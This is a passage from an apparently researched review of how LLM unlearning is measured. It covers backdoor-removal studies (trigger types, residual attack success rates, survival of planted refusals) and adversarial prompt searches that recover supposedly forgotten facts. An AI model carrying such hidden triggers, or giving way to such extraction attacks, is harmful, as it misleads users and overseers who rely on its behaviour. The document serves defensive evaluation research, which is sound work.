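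After NEEDLE, both code backdoors fired on 0% of triggered prompts in both models. The reported rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 prompts per test, so a true rate of up to 1.5% remains plausible in each test. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that made Qwen refuse ordinary requests, which still fired on 11.5% and 15.5% of triggered prompts. Kim and colleagues expected this, because the method protects the model's refusal behaviour and the planted response is a refusal.

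On Gemma, the remaining 1.7% was close to the 1.0% rate at which the planted responses appeared without a trigger. This is strong evidence that the known triggers had nearly stopped working, but weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone from the weights. NEEDLE doesn't edit the first 11 layers, so anything they compute about the trigger is still there, and the comparison of methods doesn't include a relearning test.

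Defenders usually don't know the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests a defense designed for unknown triggers on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, with triggers ranging from a single word to a whole paragraph. It reports average attack success rates of 2.9% to 5.9% with the defense. At 2.9%, a backdoor still works on about one triggered prompt in 34.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor would also disable others. They used six models with eight backdoors each, and trained each model for 20 steps to ignore one trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others.

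As a control, they did the same amount of training, about 84 million tokens, on clean text without any trigger. The attack success rates did not change. The suppression in the other runs therefore came from training on the known trigger, and a short stretch of ordinary training is not a way to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did see clean training weaken a backdoor, but over billions of tokens and in a different model.

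Bouger and colleagues also compared how each removal changed the model's activations. A backdoor tended to stop firing when the changes came close to those from removing it directly. Its attack success rate stayed high for much of training and then dropped sharply, so a tester watching only that rate would have missed most of the change before the drop.

Every trigger in these experiments was a sequence of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly learned to ignore phrases of that form. A hidden backdoor with a different kind of trigger, such as a date or a writing style, might not be affected.

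## Which measurements predict recovery better than loss does?

Recovery tests take time, and when one recovers nothing, the tester may only have chosen the wrong text or prompt. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether scores that are quick to compute right after unlearning can predict the results of recovery tests.

Researchers can test a score by applying it to many unlearned models, trying to recover the knowledge, and then scoring the models again. If the models that looked most thoroughly unlearned before the recovery attempt still do afterward, the score predicts recovery well. Researchers can also train some models on a set of facts and others on similar text without those facts, then check whether the score separates the two groups.

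The before-and-after test often uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It doesn't measure how far the scores moved. If three models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for remaining knowledge before a recovery test and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 after it, the correlation is 1, even though every model has recovered enough knowledge to raise its score by 0.4. A high correlation therefore shows that a score ranks models reliably, but not that a model with a low score has lost the knowledge.

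### How much of the answer must the tester supply?

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared five scores in this way. Two of them, perplexity and the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions, depend directly on the model's probabilities. ROUGE-L is the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's answer in the same order, with gaps allowed. Exact memorization is the share of tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct earlier tokens.

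The fifth is extraction strength:

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

Extraction strength is 1 − k/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens that the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly under greedy decoding. If the tester must supply the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, the model's extraction strength is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The score ranges from 0, when the tester must supply the whole answer, to 1, when the tester supplies none of it.

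Consider the twelve-word TOFU answer that ends by naming an author's genre, "Love Inspired". Suppose each word is one token and the original model gives each a probability of 0.9. Three different changes then produce the same modest rise in loss:

| What changed | Rise in loss | Exact memorization | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.18 nat | 0.92 | 0.92 |
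| "Love" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.18 nat | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Every word falls from 0.9 to 0.75 | 0.18 nat | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows of the table, one wrong word is assumed to take most of the lost probability. The second row is the only one where the model no longer gives the genre, and extraction strength is the only measurement that clearly separates that row from the others.

Extraction strength works well here because the fact comes at the end. If the answer were "Love Inspired was the genre in which she mostly wrote" and the model ended it with "worked" instead of "wrote", extraction strength would be 0 even though the model had named the genre correctly. The score also depends on wording. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.83 on the original answers for one TOFU forget set and 0.31 on paraphrases of them.

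Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, propose a score that identifies an answer's core tokens and corrects for biases in the model's confidence in them. If it identifies those tokens correctly, a tester could use it to follow the words that matter wherever they appear.

### Where perplexity did well and where it failed

Wang and colleagues unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU from Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. They used gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and training on "I don't know" answers, which makes 24 combinations in all. They then tried to disturb the scores in four ways:

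- They added jailbreak instructions to the questions, such as telling the model not to apologise.
- They trained linear decoders to turn the activations of middle and later layers into answers.
- They retrained the models on the forget set for one pass.
- They replaced 5% of the tokens in each text with random ones.

The table gives correlations between scores before and after three of these tests. The first number in each cell is for the forget set, and the second is for text the model should have kept.

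| Score | Jailbreak prompts | Probing | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.73 / −0.01 | 0.70 / 0.12 |
| Extraction strength | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.54 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.35 |

KL divergence gave results much like those of perplexity. When the text contained random tokens, perplexity again had correlations of 1.00, slightly higher than the 0.96 and 0.97 for extraction strength.

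Wang and colleagues recommend extraction strength because it held up best under relearning and probing. Under probing, perplexity's correlation for the text to be kept was −0.01. This is effectively zero, although they describe it as negative. A model's loss on that text therefore did not indicate how well a decoder could read the text from the model's activations, possibly because unlearning had damaged the last layers. Such damage would raise the loss without much affecting the layers that the decoders read.

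The evidence against perplexity is weaker on the forget set. Under relearning, its correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.75 for extraction strength. If each combination contributed one model, the usual 95% interval around 0.70 is about 0.41 to 0.86, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap under probing is more convincing, but exact memorization under probing did almost as well as extraction strength on the forget set and better on the other text.

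Two of the tests may also have supplied some of the knowledge they were meant to find, because relearning used the forget set itself and the decoders were trained on all of TOFU. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relearning is less suitable and put more weight on jailbreaks and probing. But the jailbreak prompts barely changed the ranking on any score except ROUGE-L, so they can't show which of the other scores is best.

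These correlations are also weak evidence about modest rises in loss. Wang and colleagues used the logarithm of perplexity, and their plots of it run up to about 200, presumably because unlearning had wrecked some of the models. Over such a range, the most damaged models largely determine the correlation. Perplexity could always separate wrecked models from healthy ones and still be useless for comparing a model whose loss rose by 0.1 nat with one whose loss rose by 0.2.

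### A zero that comes from a broken model

Extraction strength, like loss, needs to be paired with a measure of general damage. After the 10% unlearning runs on Llama-2-7B with gradient ascent and RMU, extraction strength was zero on both the forget set and the text to be kept. The forget-set result alone would look like complete success.

To compare methods fairly, Wang and colleagues mixed each unlearned model's weights with the original ones:

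mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

They looked for the largest α that preserved about 90% of the original extraction strength on the text to be kept. RMU, which had earlier appeared to forget perfectly, then showed almost no forgetting. Its forget-set extraction strength was 0.75, compared with 0.83 before unlearning. Forget-set extraction strength was 0.49 for gradient ascent, 0.37 for NPO and 0.10 for gradient difference.

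These figures show how much forgetting each method achieved once the models were about equally usable. They don't show that the unlearned RMU model still held the facts, because mixing puts some of the original weights back. The forget-set scores before mixing could not have given this ranking, because RMU and gradient ascent tied for first on them.

In another run, extraction strength on the forget set quickly reached zero during gradient ascent, while the loss kept rising. A tester who judged forgetting by the loss would have recorded steady progress even after the model had stopped completing any of the answers.

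### Models with known histories

A correlation can't show whether a score detects knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 30 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts from TOFU's largest forget set, in forms such as biographies and reworded questions. They trained another 30 on similar material without those facts. They call a score faithful if it is consistently higher for the first group, as measured by the area under the curve.

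ROUGE, a score that many unlearning papers report, had an area of 0.79. This means it ranked about 190 of the 900 possible pairs of models, one from each group, in the wrong order. Dorna and colleagues explain that a response can raise its ROUGE score by matching parts of the answer unrelated to the fact.

Dorna and colleagues also test how robust each score is. If a score indicates successful unlearning, it should not revert when the model's weights are rounded. If the model is retrained on the forget set, the score should recover no faster than it does in a model that was never trained on those facts. ROUGE did well on rounding (0.93) but poorly on relearning (0.48), because many unlearned models regained the facts faster than the comparison model learned them. Other scores have failed the rounding test. The paper cites a case in which PrivLeak, a privacy score, indicated successful unlearning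 before rounding but not after.

It is debatable whether fast relearning shows a flaw in the score. ROUGE measures the answers a model gives now, and it may do so correctly even if the model would relearn quickly. Wang and colleagues concede that a score's sensitivity to relearning could come from either the score or the unlearning method, and they pool several models and methods to reduce this problem. Criticizing the score for fast relearning is fair when someone uses it as evidence of removal, since removal implies slow relearning.

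A measurement can score well on faithfulness and still miss suppressed facts, because neither group of models in that test includes an unlearned one. In the rounding and pruning experiment described earlier, answer probability easily separated a model that had learned the TOFU facts from one that had not, but it did not detect the answers that gradient difference had suppressed and pruning brought back.

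*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to models that handle both images and text. Of 13 scores, BLEU had the highest overall reliability, which combined faithfulness with robustness to rounding and relearning. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a response shares with the reference answer. It is similar to ROUGE, which did worst in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on which TOFU's forget quality is based, was best at separating trained from untrained models but did less well on robustness.

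The two results don't directly contradict each other, since extraction strength is not among the forgetting scores that Chen and colleagues list for their framework. But they don't support the idea that one score is best for every kind of model. Chen and colleagues also give a good reason to keep likelihood-based scores such as perplexity, because these can show that a model still favours an answer it never writes out.

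### From 2% of questions to 60%

Even a faithful score applies only to the prompts the tester used. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared leakage under plain questions with leakage under prompts that a second language model had repeatedly revised. It tested seven unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 TOFU questions and used a judge model to check whether each forgotten answer had leaked.

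| Method | Plain question | Ten samples | 1,000 samples | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| IdkDPO | 0% | 0.5% | 4.75% | 22% |
| IdkNLL | 0.5% | 0.75% | 3.25% | 22% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 3.75% | 13.25% | 30% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 7.25% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 18.5% | 45.25% | 60% |

The two methods whose names begin with "Idk" train a model to say that it doesn't know, while AltPO trains it to prefer a different answer.

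NPO and SimNPO both leaked on fewer than 1 in 20 plain questions, and NPO looked slightly worse. With revised prompts, SimNPO leaked far more. Dorna and colleagues had ranked SimNPO first among eight unlearning methods on a suite of ten scores, though they warned that their ranking procedure had limits. The two studies may not have used the same trained models, but a high rank on such a suite does not guarantee that a method won't leak.

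Rybak and colleagues conclude that standard forgetting scores and a model's behavior during relearning both weakly predict what revised prompts can recover. In their table, leakage over ten samples seems to be a better predictor, and it takes little compute to measure. It ranked the seven methods in the same order as the revised prompts did, apart from a tie, although the order at the bottom of the table depends on single questions, because 0.25% is one question in 400. It also greatly underestimated how much could be recovered. For RMU, ten samples would have indicated one leaked answer, but the revised prompts recovered 66.

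As in Gupta and colleagues' similar test, some of those 66 may come from hints or lucky guesses rather than surviving facts. The model that revised the prompts could see the hidden answer and had up to 4,220 attempts at each question. It is harder to explain the differences between methods by hints and guesses, although a badly damaged model might fail to repeat even an answer that the prompt gave away.

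The methods ranked differently on WMDP. On 100 biology questions, with larger Llama models, SimNPO reached only 33%, the second-lowest figure, while IdkNLL reached 93%. The 93% does not measure retained knowledge, because the search for prompts was guided by the probability of the correct option and could sometimes push even a model that lacked the knowledge towards it. But a tester who chose an unlearning method from the TOFU results would have avoided SimNPO, one of the most resistant methods on WMDP.

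### What multiple-choice accuracy leaves out

Many WMDP papers report accuracy on four-choice questions instead of loss. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* examines twelve unlearning methods and finds that this accuracy often overstates their success. A model can choose the wrong letter and still write a useful answer to an open-ended question. Scores on general exams such as MMLU can also stay high after NPO has damaged a model's written answers.

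Feng and colleagues compared ways of scoring relearned models and found that multiple choice can also overstate recovery. A tester who scores only the answer letters could misjudge both how much the model first forgot and how much it later recovered.

The same benchmark study found that resistance depends on the kind of further training. Methods such as NPO generally held up better against retraining on part of the forget set, while methods such as RMU held up better against training on unrelated tasks. Jailbreak resistance was more closely linked to holding up against the forget-set retraining than against the unrelated training. The methods rank differently under the two kinds of training, so no single score taken beforehand could predict both rankings.

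Wang and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues worked mainly with TOFU. Fine-tuning on TOFU's invented facts substantially reduced a model's ability to follow instructions, before any unlearning. A score that works well on a model fine-tuned this way may work less well on one that learned about biology in pretraining.

### Figures to expect beside a rise in loss

Extraction strength and repeated sampling are worth adding to loss, but neither can replace a recovery test. For a claim of removal, the most informative additions are the loss of a retrained model, as a reference for judging the size of the rise, and a test on held-out facts, to check whether the knowledge returns without being taught again. Each of the other measurements is useful for avoiding a particular mistake.

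| Figure | Finding that motivates it |
|---|---|
| Loss on comparable text outside the forget set | Deleting a model's virology units raised loss on ordinary web pages more than on biology texts. |
| A retrained model's loss, or a compute penalty from a fitted curve | Filtering out a subject cost 95% of the compute for Wikipedia biology but 22% for topics in children's stories. |
| Loss on the words that carry the fact | Unlearning raised the loss on stock phrases more than on the authors' names. |
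| Extraction strength on both the forget and retain sets | RMU and gradient ascent scored zero on both. |
| Leakage over repeated samples, with a never-trained model for comparison | SimNPO leaked on 2% of plain questions but 18.5% over ten samples. |
| Written answers as well as multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy often overstated success on WMDP. |
| Accuracy on held-out facts after relearning others | Models regained at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. |
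| Answer probability after rounding and pruning | Removing the smallest 20% of weights undid nearly all the effect of gradient difference. |
| For a backdoor, the attack success rate for each trigger and the number of prompts | Fine-tuning on clean prompts shifted Gemma's predictions 18 times as much as NEEDLE did, but most triggered prompts still worked. |
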